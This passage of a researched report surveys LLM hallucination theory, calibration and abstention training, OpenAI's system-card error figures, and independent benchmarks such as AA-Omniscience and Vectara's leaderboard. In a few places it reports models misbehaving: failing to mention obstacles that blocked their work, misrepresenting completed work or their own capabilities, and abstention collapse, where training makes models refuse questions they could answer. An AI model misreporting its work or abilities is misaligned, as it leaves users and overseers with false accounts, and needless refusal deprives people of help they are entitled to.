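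OpenAI's paper replies more simply that a program would never hallucinate if it answered only what a calculator and a fixed database of questions and answers could cover, and said "I don't know" to everything else. Xu and colleagues concede the point: "If an LLM never answers, then it will never hallucinate." They add that their argument applies again as soon as a model answers questions outside its training data. *Hallucination as a Computational Boundary* (2025) maintains that hallucination is unavoidable by counting silence or refusal as a failure to complete the task, although a refusal, while unhelpful, tells the user nothing false.

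A language model can avoid stating falsehoods by abstaining, but one that declines nearly every question is useless. A useful assistant has to abstain on the questions it would get wrong and answer the others, so it needs some way to tell them apart.

### Testing Habib's argument

Habib thought that models already had this ability before preference training spoiled it. Kalai and Vempala seem to say the opposite, since in their account later training reduces hallucination but makes calibration worse, but the two claims use "calibration" differently. Kalai and Vempala call a model calibrated if it produces each kind of statement about as often as it occurs in real text, whereas Habib means that the model is right about as often as its confidence suggests. A model that replied "I don't know" to every question about an obscure birthday would be badly calibrated in the first sense, because that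 reply is rare in ordinary text, but it could be perfectly calibrated in the second.

When Habib spoke, the best-known evidence was two charts from OpenAI's GPT-4 report, which Kalai and Vempala reprint. The pre-trained model's confidence closely matched its accuracy, but the match was clearly worse after reinforcement learning. The charts cover one model on multiple-choice questions with single-letter answers.

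Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues at Apple ran a much broader test in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025). They put open questions to models from several families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, and drew 50 answers to each question. They then grouped the answers with the same meaning and took the largest group's share as the model's confidence. If 35 of 50 answers amount to "Paris", the confidence is 70%. In more than 650 experiments on trivia and mathematics, nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, including the smallest. Many of the models with further training were not, and these were typically overconfident.

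In a comparison that comes close to isolating the cause, Nakkiran and colleagues tested three versions of the same Mistral model: the base model, a version fine-tuned on example answers, and a version further trained on preferences using direct preference optimization. The first two were fairly well calibrated and the third was significantly worse. They attribute the difference to the training objective. Pre-training and fine-tuning on examples both penalise a model for misplaced probability, so correcting overconfidence reduces the penalty. Training that only maximises a reward does not guarantee that correcting overconfidence will increase the reward.

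Habib was therefore largely right about what happens in training. The evidence gives weaker support to his conclusion that the rest should be "much easier". Nakkiran and colleagues measured confidence by repeated sampling, which requires many answers per question, whereas Habib spoke of asking the model how sure it is. They also found that step-by-step reasoning disrupted calibration on mathematics even in base models, which became underconfident. This complicates his plan, because such reasoning has since become a standard way to make models more accurate.

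Calibration alone also isn't enough for a developer to decide which answers to withhold. Kalai and Vempala mention a weather forecaster who gives the yearly average chance of rain every day and is perfectly calibrated. Likewise, a model that gets 30% of obscure questions right and reports 30% confidence in every answer is calibrated, but its confidence is the same for right and wrong answers.

Developers had not generally preserved calibration by the date Habib gave, either. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) describes reinforcement learning with right-or-wrong rewards as the dominant way to train reasoning models, and notes that it worsens calibration and increases hallucination. The paper proposes an extra reward that favours agreement among correct answers to the same question and disagreement among incorrect ones. Adding this reward improves the model's calibration and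 makes its confidence better at separating right answers from wrong. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (September 2026) still argued that standard training would keep damaging calibration until evaluators measured it.

### Training models to abstain

Researchers have also tried to train models directly to abstain. In R-Tuning, as *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) describes it, trainers first have the model answer a set of questions. They then fine-tune it on the correct answers, adding "I am sure" where the model was right and "I am unsure" where it was wrong. Other methods put the penalty rule into the training reward. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) gives 1 for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −λ for an error, so answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining only when the model's confidence is above λ/(1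 + λ). This is the exam rule with λ in place of t/(1 − t). The paper suggests a λ of 1 for homework help (a threshold of 50%) and 100 for medical diagnosis (about 99%).

Rewarding models for abstaining during training works to a degree. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that moderate rewards significantly reduced wrong answers without severely hurting performance, particularly in larger models. This supports OpenAI's account of incentives better than OpenAI's own prompting experiments do, because the rewards changed what the models learned.

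The same rewards can also teach a model to abstain too readily. *KARL* (2026) describes an "abstention collapse" under fixed rewards of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. The training method samples several responses to a question and reinforces the better ones. On a hard question, the sample often contains only wrong answers and abstentions, so abstaining scores highest, and these samples dominate what the model learns about when to abstain. A model trained this way could report a very low hallucination rate while refusing questions it might have learned to answer. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (October 2026) reviews several of these methods and concludes that their earlier successes do not determine which one will improve a particular model on a limited training budget.

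### Deadlines and search

None of these theorems predicts when error rates will fall. The inevitability proof would also hold for a model that made one mistake in a billion answers, so it can't refute a forecast that hallucination will be "largely eliminated". The abstention argument shows that a model without hallucinations is possible, but not when a useful one will arrive or how many questions it would decline. The singleton result does count against the hope that more training text will be enough. Kalai and Vempala note that in many kinds of data a constant share of items appears exactly once, however large the collection grows. A forecaster who relies on scale alone therefore needs another reason to expect errors about obscure facts to disappear.

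Whether a language model must state falsehoods depends more on whether it can search than on its scale. A birthday printed in a single obituary is hard to learn in pre-training, but a search assistant only needs to find that page. Xu and colleagues accept that their general theorem does not apply to models that receive outside knowledge about the correct answers. Kalai and Vempala see no statistical reason why a model must depart from a document it is given, since a system could check the answer against the document and filter out mistakes. Theory therefore sets no minimum rate for the faithfulness errors that matter most in a search assistant.

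OpenAI's paper points out that even with search, right-or-wrong grading still rewards guessing when the model finds no confident answer, and that search may not help with miscalculation. Some answers can't be found, such as the birthday of someone who never made it public, so OpenAI expects accuracy to stay below 100% whatever a model's size or search ability. Only testing can show how often an assistant finds the right page, reads it correctly, and admits when there is none.

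## What developers report about their own models

OpenAI has published the longest series of figures on factual errors in its own models, and an early entry showed an increase. In April 2025, when Habib's one-year forecast ran out, OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini, which reason step by step before they answer. Both made more errors than the older o1 on a test about people. Candid.Technology reported that o3 hallucinated 33% of the time, twice as often as o1, though it was also the most accurate of the three. It made more claims than the other two, both right and wrong. OpenAI wrote that "more research is needed" to understand the result.

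### From GPT-5 to GPT-5.3 Instant

The successor to o3 was gpt-5-thinking, part of GPT-5. OpenAI listed fewer hallucinations among GPT-5's "significant advances". Aigazine published figures for three consecutive versions from the later GPT-5.2 card.

| Model | Claims with an error | Responses with at least one major error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Thinking | 1.1% | 7.3% |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 1.5% | 8.8% |
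| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 0.8% | 5.8% |

OpenAI used thousands of prompts designed to resemble real ChatGPT conversations, and a model with web access checked the replies. These figures aren't comparable to o3's 33%, which comes from a test about people and doesn't count individual claims in everyday replies.

GPT-5.2 made 47% fewer wrong claims than GPT-5.1 and gave 34% fewer responses with a major error. Compared with GPT-5, the reductions were smaller, at 27% and 21%, because GPT-5.1 did worse than GPT-5 on both measures.

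The two columns look far apart, but simple arithmetic connects them. If each claim has a probability e of being wrong, and errors occur independently, a response with n claims contains at least one error with probability

1 − (1 − e)ⁿ

For e = 0.8%, this gives 5.5% for seven claims and 6.2% for eight, close to the reported 5.8%. Real replies may well contain more claims. The response column counts only major errors, and errors may cluster in a few replies, both of which lower the response rate. With 20 independent claims per reply and every error counted, the rate would be about 15%. For someone who relies on whole answers, the more useful figure is 5.8%, or about one reply in 17 with a major error.

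GPT-5.3 Instant became ChatGPT's default model in March 2026. OpenAI reported that errors in its internal tests fell by 26.8% with web search and by 19.7% in high-stakes fields without it, according to Catenaa's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.3 Targets AI Hallucinations* (2026).

Neither percentage shows how much search helps, because each compares the new model with an older one when both have search or both lack it. If the older model had been wrong on 10% of claims without search and 5% with it, the new model would be wrong on 8.0% and 3.7%. But the two reductions could be the same even if search had made both models worse.

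### How OpenAI tests its 2026 models

GPT-5.5 Instant replaced GPT-5.3 Instant as the default in May 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) describes three sets of test prompts:

- prompts representative of ChatGPT conversations that involve many factual claims;
- conversations, stripped of identifying details, that users of earlier models had flagged as containing factual errors;
- difficult medical, legal and financial prompts, which OpenAI calls "high stakes".

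For each set, a model grader with web access checks the responses for factual errors. OpenAI then reports the share of claims with an error and the share of responses with at least one. The launch page didn't specify whether OpenAI was comparing numbers or shares of false claims. Both of the card's measures are shares, so a model can't lower its claim-level rate just by writing less.

Shorter replies lower the response-level rate. But on the card's health tests, GPT-5.5 Instant wrote longer replies than its predecessor, averaging 1,922 characters on HealthBench, up from 1,724. So brevity probably doesn't explain the medical part of the improvement.

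OpenAI deliberately chose hard prompts, because a test can't show which model is better if every model makes almost no mistakes. It warns that the resulting values "do not reflect production prevalence", or how often errors occur in ordinary use. The absolute rates should therefore be higher than a typical user would see. The warning also applies to the relative reductions, since a model that halves its errors on difficult legal prompts may reduce its errors on everyday questions by a larger or smaller fraction.

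The user-flagged set has a further bias, which favors the newer model. If two models each get 10% of questions wrong, independently of each other, and are tested only on questions the older one always gets wrong, the older model will have an error rate of 100% and the newer one about 10%. The newer model then appears to make about 90% fewer errors, although the two are equally accurate over all questions. OpenAI collected its flagged conversations from users of "prior models" without specifying which, so the size of this bias is unknown. It can't account for the headline result, because OpenAI reported a larger reduction on the high-stakes prompts than on the flagged ones.

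The grader's mistakes can also distort the comparison, especially when false claims are rare. If two models each make 10,000 claims, and 150 of the older model's and 80 of the newer model's are false, the true error rate falls by 47%. A grader that catches 90% of false claims and wrongly flags 0.5% of true ones would flag about 184 claims from the older model and 122 from the newer, a drop of 34%.

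| | Older model | Newer model | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims that are false | 150 | 80 | 47% |
| False claims that the grader catches | 135 | 72 | |
| True claims that the grader wrongly flags | 49 | 50 | |
| Claims that the grader flags | 184 | 122 | 34% |

In this example, false alarms hide part of the newer model's improvement. A grader can also err in the developer's favour. If an assistant repeats a false statement from a web page and the grader finds the same page, the grader may mark the statement as true.

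Even a perfect grader needs a rule for replies that correct themselves. OpenAI illustrated the gains in GPT-5.5 Instant with its reply to a photographed algebra exercise that contains a mistake. The reply first calls the work correct, then points out that the answer doesn't satisfy the original equation, identifies the faulty step and gives the right solution. OpenAI presents this as a better answer than GPT-5.3 Instant's, and it is, because the older model's answer is wrongly that the equation has no real solution. But a strict grader would still count the newer model's reply as containing at least one error.

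### What a 52.5% reduction means

On its launch page, OpenAI summarized these tests in two comparisons with GPT-5.3 Instant: the 52.5% cut in hallucinated claims on high-stakes prompts, and a 37.3% cut in inaccurate claims on difficult conversations that users had flagged. The table applies the 52.5% cut to two hypothetical starting rates and to replies of ten claims with independent errors.

| | Starting at 20% | Starting at 2% |
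|---|---|---|
| Share of claims that are wrong after the cut | 9.5% | 0.95% |
| Wrong claims avoided per 1,000 | 105 | 10.5 |
| Replies with an error before the cut | 89% | 18% |
| Replies with an error after the cut | 63% | 9% |

The same percentage cut removes ten times as many false claims when the starting rate is 20% as when it is 2%. At 20%, most replies still contain a false claim after the cut, while at 2%, the cut removes few false claims but halves the share of replies with an error. OpenAI charts the measured rates in the system card but gives only the reductions on the launch page.

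Neither measure records how much a reply leaves out. A model could reduce both rates by making only safe, general statements or by referring the user to a professional. The health tests again offer some reassurance. On HealthBench Professional, which covers clinicians' uses, GPT-5.5 Instant's length-adjusted score was 5.5 points higher than GPT-5.3 Instant's. The card has no similar check for law or finance.

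### GPT-5.6: two cards, two baselines

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) compared GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-5.5 using only conversations that users had flagged. Sol made "slightly fewer factual errors", measured by the share of responses with any error, and repeated the specific errors users had reported significantly less often.

In August, OpenAI released an updated Sol for ChatGPT and tested it on all three prompt sets. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) reports that this time Sol reduced factual error rates by roughly 60% on each set. The smaller GPT-5.6 Luna reduced them by more than 60% on high-stakes prompts but by only about 30% on the other two sets.

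Both the model and the baseline changed between the two cards. OpenAI compared Sol in July with GPT-5.5, which reasons before it answers, and in August with GPT-5.5 Instant, the faster model that Sol was replacing in ChatGPT. The August comparison is the relevant one for people who used the default model, but it doesn't show that OpenAI's best available model had become 60% more accurate. The July result suggests a much smaller improvement in the best model.

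Two successive cuts can add up to a large one. If GPT-5.5 Instant made 52.5% fewer errors than GPT-5.3 Instant on high-stakes prompts, and Sol then removed 60% of the rest, the remaining share is

0.475 × 0.40 = 0.19

That would be slightly more than a fivefold reduction between March and August 2026. Metaculus had asked about a reduction of that size from GPT-4 by June 2025. The multiplication is valid only if the prompts, the grader and GPT-5.5 Instant stayed the same, but OpenAI updated that model in both May and June. OpenAI also cautions in the August card that its disallowed-content scores are generally not comparable with those in earlier cards, because its graders and datasets change. The same reasoning applies to scores for factual errors.

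The July card also contains the closest OpenAI comes to measuring an error rate in ordinary use. In what it calls deployment simulation, OpenAI takes past ChatGPT conversations with the older model, from users who let it use their data to improve models, and removes the last reply. The new model writes a replacement, and another model labels it for bad behaviour. OpenAI repeats the process with the older model so that it can compare the two under the same conditions.

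The simulation predicted that Sol would conceal uncertainty 10% less often than GPT-5.5 and misrepresent completed work about 30% less often. Some other behaviours increased, but OpenAI does not consider the increases particularly risky. It says that the overall rate of fabricated facts is "very low" and that its judge for that category is imprecise. When OpenAI checked the method against real traffic, the estimates were typically off by a factor of 1.5, so an estimate of 10 cases per 100,000 replies could easily correspond to 7 or 15 in real use.

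These estimates don't give a hallucination rate for ChatGPT. OpenAI identifies misaligned behaviour by judging the model's written reasoning, so "fabricated facts" probably covers inventions that leave some trace there. A wrong date that the model reproduces from its training, with no sign of doubt in the reasoning, might not count. The method could measure ordinary factual errors if OpenAI used a grader that checks each claim. It would also avoid the bias of using prompts chosen because an earlier model had failed on them.

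### GPT-6 Astra and its successors

OpenAI again used the user-flagged conversations and the two measures from July to test GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports "substantially fewer factual errors" than GPT-5.6 Sol and significantly fewer repeats of errors that users had reported. The differences were largest when the models had very little time to reason. OpenAI expects error rates in ordinary use to be much lower than in this test.

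The next release, GPT-6.1 Terra in October, was a cheaper model for high-volume work. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.1 Terra* advertised "A significant step up on factuality and coding" compared with the older GPT-5.6 Terra. The hallucination section of OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) again covers cases that users flagged.

GPT-6.2 followed in November. The section headings in OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* cover professional documents, computer use, code and cybersecurity, but not factuality. OpenAI did disclose that, in two tests of a related kind of honesty, the new models failed more often than GPT-6 Astra to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) calls this "Blocker Deception". Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduce these omissions, so the rate depends on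 the product as well as the model.

The following table puts the main release figures side by side.

| Model | Prompts | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3, April 2025 | A test about people | Hallucination rate | 33%, twice o1's rate |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | Prompts resembling real conversations | Claims; responses with a major error | 0.8%; 5.8% |
| GPT-5.3 Instant, March 2026 | Internal tests, including high-stakes fields | Errors | Down 26.8% with search, 19.7% without |
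| GPT-5.5 Instant, May 2026 | High-stakes; user-flagged | Claims | Down 52.5%; down 37.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, July 2026 | User-flagged | Responses with any error | Slightly lower than GPT-5.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, August 2026 | All three sets | Factual error rates | Down roughly 60% from GPT-5.5 Instant |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | User-flagged | Responses with any error | Substantially lower than GPT-5.6 Sol |

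Most neighbouring rows differ in their prompts, measure or baseline, so the table can't be used to calculate a yearly rate of improvement. It does show that from GPT-5.2 onwards, OpenAI reported fewer factual errors than in an earlier model chosen for comparison, across several kinds of prompt, and that at least some of the reductions were large. Altman's forecast of a "much, much better place" looks reasonable on this evidence, though OpenAI's largest reported reductions came a year or more after his deadline of June 2025.

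### The 4.2% figure for GPT-6 Astra

The results table on OpenAI's 2026 launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, shows 12.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 4.2% for Astra on an "Internal hallucination benchmark". The row gives neither the prompts nor the denominator. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new model aces the benchmarks* (2026) reported the difference as a fall in Astra's "hallucination rate", which many readers would misread as meaning that about 4% of the model's answers are false.

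The benchmark probably measured something narrower, namely how often a model misrepresents what it can do. OpenAI placed the row under "Alignment", next to tests of whether a model exceeds its permissions. On the same page, its discussion of alignment describes a "capability-hallucination evaluation" in which Astra made fewer misleading claims about its own capabilities. It also says that in one evaluation Astra was three times less likely than Sol to misrepresent its "capabilities and affordances", meaning what it can do and which actions are open to it. The ratio of 12.2 to 4.2 is 2.9, which is close to that figure.

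OpenAI's other tests of deceptive statements to users fit less well. In the system card, Sol's failure rate at maximum reasoning effort was four times Astra's for misreporting in coding tasks and ten times Astra's when the search tool was unavailable. The 4.2% figure is therefore most likely the rate at which Astra made false claims about itself, although OpenAI does not explicitly connect the row to that evaluation.

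A false claim of this kind might be a chatbot's promise to send a reminder tomorrow when it has no way to send one. This is a hallucination in the ordinary sense, and it can harm a user who relies on the reminder. But a model can get better at describing itself without learning anything about medicine or history. For example, developers can list a model's tools in its instructions and train it to consult the list, which would not help it recall an obscure birthday.

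The reasoning effort behind the figure is also uncertain. OpenAI describes all scores in the table as "the maximum at any effort." In most rows the maximum is the best result, but in a row where lower is better, it could mean either the lowest rate or the highest.

OpenAI left this row blank for Anthropic's Claude models and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, although it gave results for three Claude models on a test of safe computer use in the same part of the table. In the 2026 cards, it likewise compares factual errors only between its own models. These comparisons can help someone decide whether to move from one version of ChatGPT to the next, but choosing between ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini requires results from the same questions and the same grader, which independent testers such as Artificial Analysis provide.

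## Independent tests of models answering from memory or from a given text

Artificial Analysis measures factuality errors with a test called AA-Omniscience, which asks every developer's models the same questions without a search tool, so they have to answer from memory. Vectara, a company that sells tools for detecting and correcting hallucinations, measures faithfulness errors for its leaderboard by giving each model an article and asking for a summary that adds nothing to it.

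### How AA-Omniscience works

The original version of AA-Omniscience, launched in November 2025, has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six domains: business, health, law, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and a group covering science, engineering and mathematics. Jackson and colleagues had GPT-5 write the questions from authoritative sources, then rewrite or drop any that were ambiguous or depended on the wording of one document. They also tested the questions on models from many developers to keep the set hard. One example question in their grading instructions is which Arkansas county contained the 79-acre farm in *Loveless v. Diehl*, a 1963 case in the state's Supreme Court. The test therefore measures what models do near the limits of their knowledge, so its error rates should be much higher than those for everyday questions.

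Each model is told that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer. A model grader then compares the reply with the reference answer. The grader is lenient with hedged guesses. For example, it counts a reply that opens with "I am not aware" and then suggests two possible names as an abstention, which SimpleQA would not. It is strict about exact details, and marks "1.5" wrong when the correct software version is "1.5.0".

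Artificial Analysis publishes each model's accuracy, its net score (correct answers minus wrong ones) and its hallucination rate, taken over non-correct responses. Any two of the three give the number a user probably cares about most:

wrong answers per 100 questions = (100 − accuracy) × hallucination rate

wrong answers per 100 questions = accuracy − net score

For example, a model with 61.6% accuracy and a 49.8% hallucination rate fails to answer 38.4 of every 100 questions correctly. It gives wrong answers to 49.8% of those, or about 19 questions, which makes its net score about 42.

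### Standings in November 2026

Artificial Analysis moved its AA-Omniscience test to version 1.1 in October 2026. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the new set has 3,000 questions and its scores are not directly comparable with the old ones. At the start of November, before the release of GPT-6.2 Astra, *AA-Omniscience v1.1* showed Google's Gemini 4 Argon with the lowest hallucination rate, 4%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 was the most accurate model, at 68%, and had a net score of 46. Those two figures imply that, of every 100 questions, it failed to answer 32 correctly and gave wrong answers to about 22 of those, a hallucination rate of about 69%.

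Argon was not the best source of answers, despite its 4% hallucination rate. Its net score was outside the top three, and so no higher than Fable 5.1's 46. Together, these two figures limit its accuracy to about 49%. Argon gave between two and four wrong answers per 100 questions, but it left at least half the questions without a correct answer.

Another Google model, Gemini 4 Carbon, had the highest net score, 54, and a hallucination rate of 11%. That works out to about 59 correct answers and 5 wrong ones per 100 questions. Fable 5.1 gives about 9 more correct answers than Carbon, but also 17 more wrong ones. It is the better choice only if a wrong answer does less than about half as much harm as a correct one does good. That may be true for someone who checks every answer anyway, but it is unlikely to be for a patient reading about drug doses.

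A model can easily achieve a low hallucination rate without knowing anything. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis found that MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model that probably holds little specialist knowledge, had the lowest rate on the original test, at 1%. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that the net score has a similar weakness. A model that declined every question would score 0, which would have placed it fourth among the 36 models they first tested.

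### Changes over a year

The table follows the leading models of three developers. The counts are per 100 questions and were calculated from the published figures with the two formulas above, so they may be off by a point or two. Every row except Gemini 4 Carbon's uses the original questions.

| Model and date | Correct | Wrong | Declined or partly correct | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
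| Claude Opus 4.1, November 2025 | 36 | 31 | 33 | 48% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, September 2026 | 67 | 24 | 9 | 73% |
| GPT-5, November 2025 | 39 | 49 | 12 | 81% |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | 57 | 37 | 6 | 86% |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 63 | 19 | 18 | 51% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | 54 | 41 | 5 | 88% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, November 2026 | 59 | 5 | 36 | 11% |

Wrong answers fell in all three model families, but for different reasons. Anthropic's newer model answers far more questions correctly than Opus 4.1 and declines far fewer. Its hallucination rate rose from 48% to 73%, which on its own would suggest that Claude had got worse, even though a user asking these questions would receive fewer false answers.

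Google's models changed in the opposite way. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported that Gemini 3 Pro had a net score of 13, the best at the time, mainly because of its accuracy. The model almost never declined to answer. Carbon's accuracy is only about five points higher, on a different set of questions, but it declines to answer most of the questions it doesn't know.

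OpenAI's models became more accurate between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 but guessed slightly more often when they lacked the answer. Artificial Analysis (2026) measured a drop in the hallucination rate from 92% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% with GPT-6 Astra, both at maximum reasoning effort. Astra's accuracy was also four points higher than Sol's, so refusing more questions does not fully explain the lower rate. Wrong answers fell from about 38 per 100 questions to 19. The table's row for Astra combines this 51% with the net score of 44 from the slightly lower "high" setting.

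xAI's Grok shows what a lower rate can cost. Grok 4 had 39% accuracy and a 64% hallucination rate in November 2025. By April 2026, Jackson and colleagues listed a version of Grok 4.20 with the lowest rate of any model, 17%. Its net score was not among the top three, however, and was therefore no higher than 20. That means it answered at most about 32% of the questions correctly, fewer than Grok 4 had.

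Artificial Analysis (2026) also changed its grader to GPT-5.6 Luna in August 2026, and most models moved by less than a point on its overall Intelligence Index. AA-Omniscience is only one part of that index, so its scores could have moved by more, but a change of a few points would be small compared with OpenAI's rise from a net score of about −10 to 44.

### Two figures for GPT-6 Astra

In the same week in September, readers could find hallucination rates of 4.2% and 51% for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI reported the 4.2%, which most likely measures how often the model makes false claims about what it can do. The 51% comes from AA-Omniscience. Both can be right because they measure different things. A model may describe its own tools accurately and still guess when asked about an obscure court case.

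The 51% is also a share of non-correct responses only. In the same results, about 19% of all questions got wrong answers, or about 23% of attempted ones if partly correct answers are excluded. None of these figures is an error rate for ordinary use, since few people ask questions this hard, and many who do will let the model search.

The test also differs from everyday use in reasoning effort. The 51% applies to Astra at maximum effort, but OpenAI set the default to medium.

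Forlini compared archived copies of the launch page and found that OpenAI's figure had also changed. Astra's rate went from 4.2% to 2% on the day of release and then back to 4.2%, and Sol's went from 12.2% to 9.4% and back. OpenAI told her that most evaluations have noise "within a few percentage points", depending on the exact version of the model and the run. Noise of that size is large relative to a rate of 4.2%. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford, told her that the system card gives "barely any details about the evaluation", not even the number of test items. Without those details, outsiders can't recalculate the 4.2% in other units, as they can with the 51%.

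### Summaries of a supplied text

Vectara has run its leaderboard since 2023, and the *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) counted more than 160 models on the original version.

1. The model receives an article and an instruction to summarise it using only the information in the passage, without inferring anything or drawing on its own knowledge.
2. Vectara's detector, a model called HHEM, compares the summary with the article and gives it a score between 0 and 1. Anything below 0.5 counts as a hallucination.
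3. The hallucination rate is the share of summaries that fall below 0.5.

Refusals don't count towards the hallucination rate. If a model summarises 80 of 100 articles and HHEM flags 4 of the summaries, its rate is 5%. If it had also summarised the other 20, with errors in half of them, its rate would have been 14%. Vectara therefore publishes an answer rate beside the hallucination rate, and it limited its list of the top 25 models to those that answered at least 95% of the time.

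By late 2025 the best models had similar scores on the original leaderboard, which used 1,000 articles. Vectara replaced these with more than 7,700, some as long as 32,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process), from fields including law, medicine, finance and technology. About half are simple, like a magazine piece on panic attacks, and the rest are complex, like a manual explaining how the voltage on each pin of a chip determines how a device starts up.

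Rates on the new set were much higher than before. Google's small Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest, at 3.3%. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, Grok 4 and DeepSeek-R1 were all above 10%, and the newly released Gemini 3 Pro was at 13.6%.

Vectara ran many of the same models on both sets, so the models had not become worse. They made more errors on longer and more complex articles, as Vectara had expected. Length may raise the error rate partly because each summary is scored as a whole, as with OpenAI's response-level rates. The instructions allowed a summary to be up to a fifth of the article's length, so summaries of longer articles could contain more statements, and one wrong statement is enough for the whole summary to be counted as an error.

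Some of the increase may also come from the detector. According to the FaithJudge poster, detectors like HHEM perform poorly on a set of difficult, hand-annotated summaries. A model grader that was first shown several annotated summaries of the same article agreed with the human labels much more often. If HHEM makes more mistakes on technical manuals than on news stories, the new rates partly reflect those mistakes.

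Vectara's test is closer than AA-Omniscience to what a search assistant does once it has found a page. It doesn't test the search itself, because every model receives the right document, and it doesn't check whether the document is true. It also doesn't penalize omissions, so a summary of a drug leaflet could leave out the most important warning and still get a perfect score. A model that adds a true and helpful fact that isn't in the document breaks the test's rules. The same knowledge would earn credit on AA-Omniscience, but that test covers only short answers, in English, from mostly American and British sources, and it doesn't measure whether a model keeps to a text it is given.

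A good result on one test is a poor guide to the other, because admitting "I don't know" is a different skill from copying facts accurately out of a long document. Gemini 3 Pro had the best net score on AA-Omniscience in November 2025 but was not in Vectara's top 25. Jackson and colleagues ranked Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the three models with the lowest hallucination rates, yet its rate on Vectara's test was above 10%.

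### Whether more capable models hallucinate less

More capable models usually answer more factual questions correctly, and the leading models of late 2026 gave fewer wrong answers on AA-Omniscience than their predecessors. Capability is much less closely tied to whether a model says "I don't know" when it lacks the answer.

Among models with published parameters, Jackson and colleagues found that larger ones were more accurate but did not have consistently lower hallucination rates. NVIDIA's Nemotron Nano 9B V2, with nine billion parameters, had a better net score than some larger models. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B guessed less than Kimi K2 Thinking and Grok 4 Fast and so beat them, although they were stronger on general tests. Anthropic's small Claude 4.5 Haiku had only 16% accuracy but a hallucination rate of 26%, the lowest at launch. It still gave about 22 wrong answers per 100 questions,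 compared with 16 correct ones. Jackson and colleagues suggest that such a model may suit work with tools, because it can detect when it needs to look something up.

The hallucination rate also becomes harder to keep low as accuracy rises. If a model answers 68% of the questions correctly, its hallucination rate is measured on the remaining 32%, which are probably the hardest for it. It may have enough information about those subjects to produce a convincing wrong answer, where a weaker model would have nothing to offer. This could explain part of Fable 5.1's high rate, but Carbon had a rate of 11% at 59% accuracy, which suggests that a model can answer many questions correctly and still decline most of the others.

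In Vectara's results, some of the most capable models did worse than small ones. The strong reasoning models with error rates above 10% may have been more likely to draw conclusions from an article, which is useful in most work but counts as an error when the model has been told not to infer. Vectara's figures don't test that explanation.

Developers can influence how readily a model guesses, and leaderboards can give them a reason to. Kalai and his co-authors had complained that the main leaderboards reward guessing. Artificial Analysis's current Intelligence Index gives a 10% weight to accuracy on AA-Omniscience and a 5% weight to the share of non-correct responses that are not hallucinations. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, gets 20 wrong and declines 20. If it instead guessed on the 20 it had declined and got 4 right, it would gain 0.4 points on the index for accuracy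 and lose 2.5 for hallucination.

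## Controlled tests of models with web search

Between 2022 and 2024, AI companies connected their chatbots to web search but did not eliminate hallucination. Perplexity launched its search assistant in December 2022. In February 2023, Microsoft added a chatbot running on an OpenAI model to its Bing search engine and promised "more complete answers". In May 2024, Google began placing AI Overviews, summaries written by a language model, above ordinary search results in the United States. OpenAI opened ChatGPT search to paying subscribers on October 31, 2024, and later to everyone.

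At the end of May 2024, after one of Google's AI Overviews had recommended glue as a pizza ingredient, Liz Reid, the head of Google Search, wrote that AI Overviews generally don't hallucinate in the way other language-model products do. She said their errors usually came from a misread query, a misread nuance on a web page, or a shortage of good pages. In all three cases the user still gets a false statement presented as fact, so Reid's claim holds only if hallucination is defined more narrowly as making something up.

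Shuster and others (2021), in *Retrieval Augmentation Reduces Hallucination in Conversation*, added retrieval to dialogue models, and human judges found substantially less made-up knowledge in the replies. Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, had people check the citations in answers from Bing Chat, Perplexity and two smaller services. The citations fully supported only about half of the sentences, and about a quarter of the citations did not support the sentence they were attached to.

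Neither study shows how much search helps a modern model. Measuring that requires asking the same model the same questions with and without search.

### HalluHard

*HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison for two leading models of late 2025, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Thinking. Its benchmark has 950 opening questions: 250 each in law, academic research and medicine, and 200 in programming. Two hundred of the legal questions come from the set that Magesh and colleagues used to test legal research tools. In a typical bar exam question, the model has to decide whether a court may hear a witness testify that a man on trial for assault said, the night before the assault, that he was going to visit his mother 1,000 miles away.

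The research questions draw on papers published up to 2023. Half of these papers have more than 1,000 citations, and half have between 5 and 30. The medical questions draw on clinical guidelines that were public before 2023. Fan and colleagues chose older papers so that the models would have seen them in training. The benchmark therefore largely leaves out recent events, where search should help most.

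Each conversation has three turns. After the model answers the opening question, a second model playing the user reads the conversation and writes a follow-up question, then does the same after the next answer. Every question ends with an instruction to support factual claims with citations.

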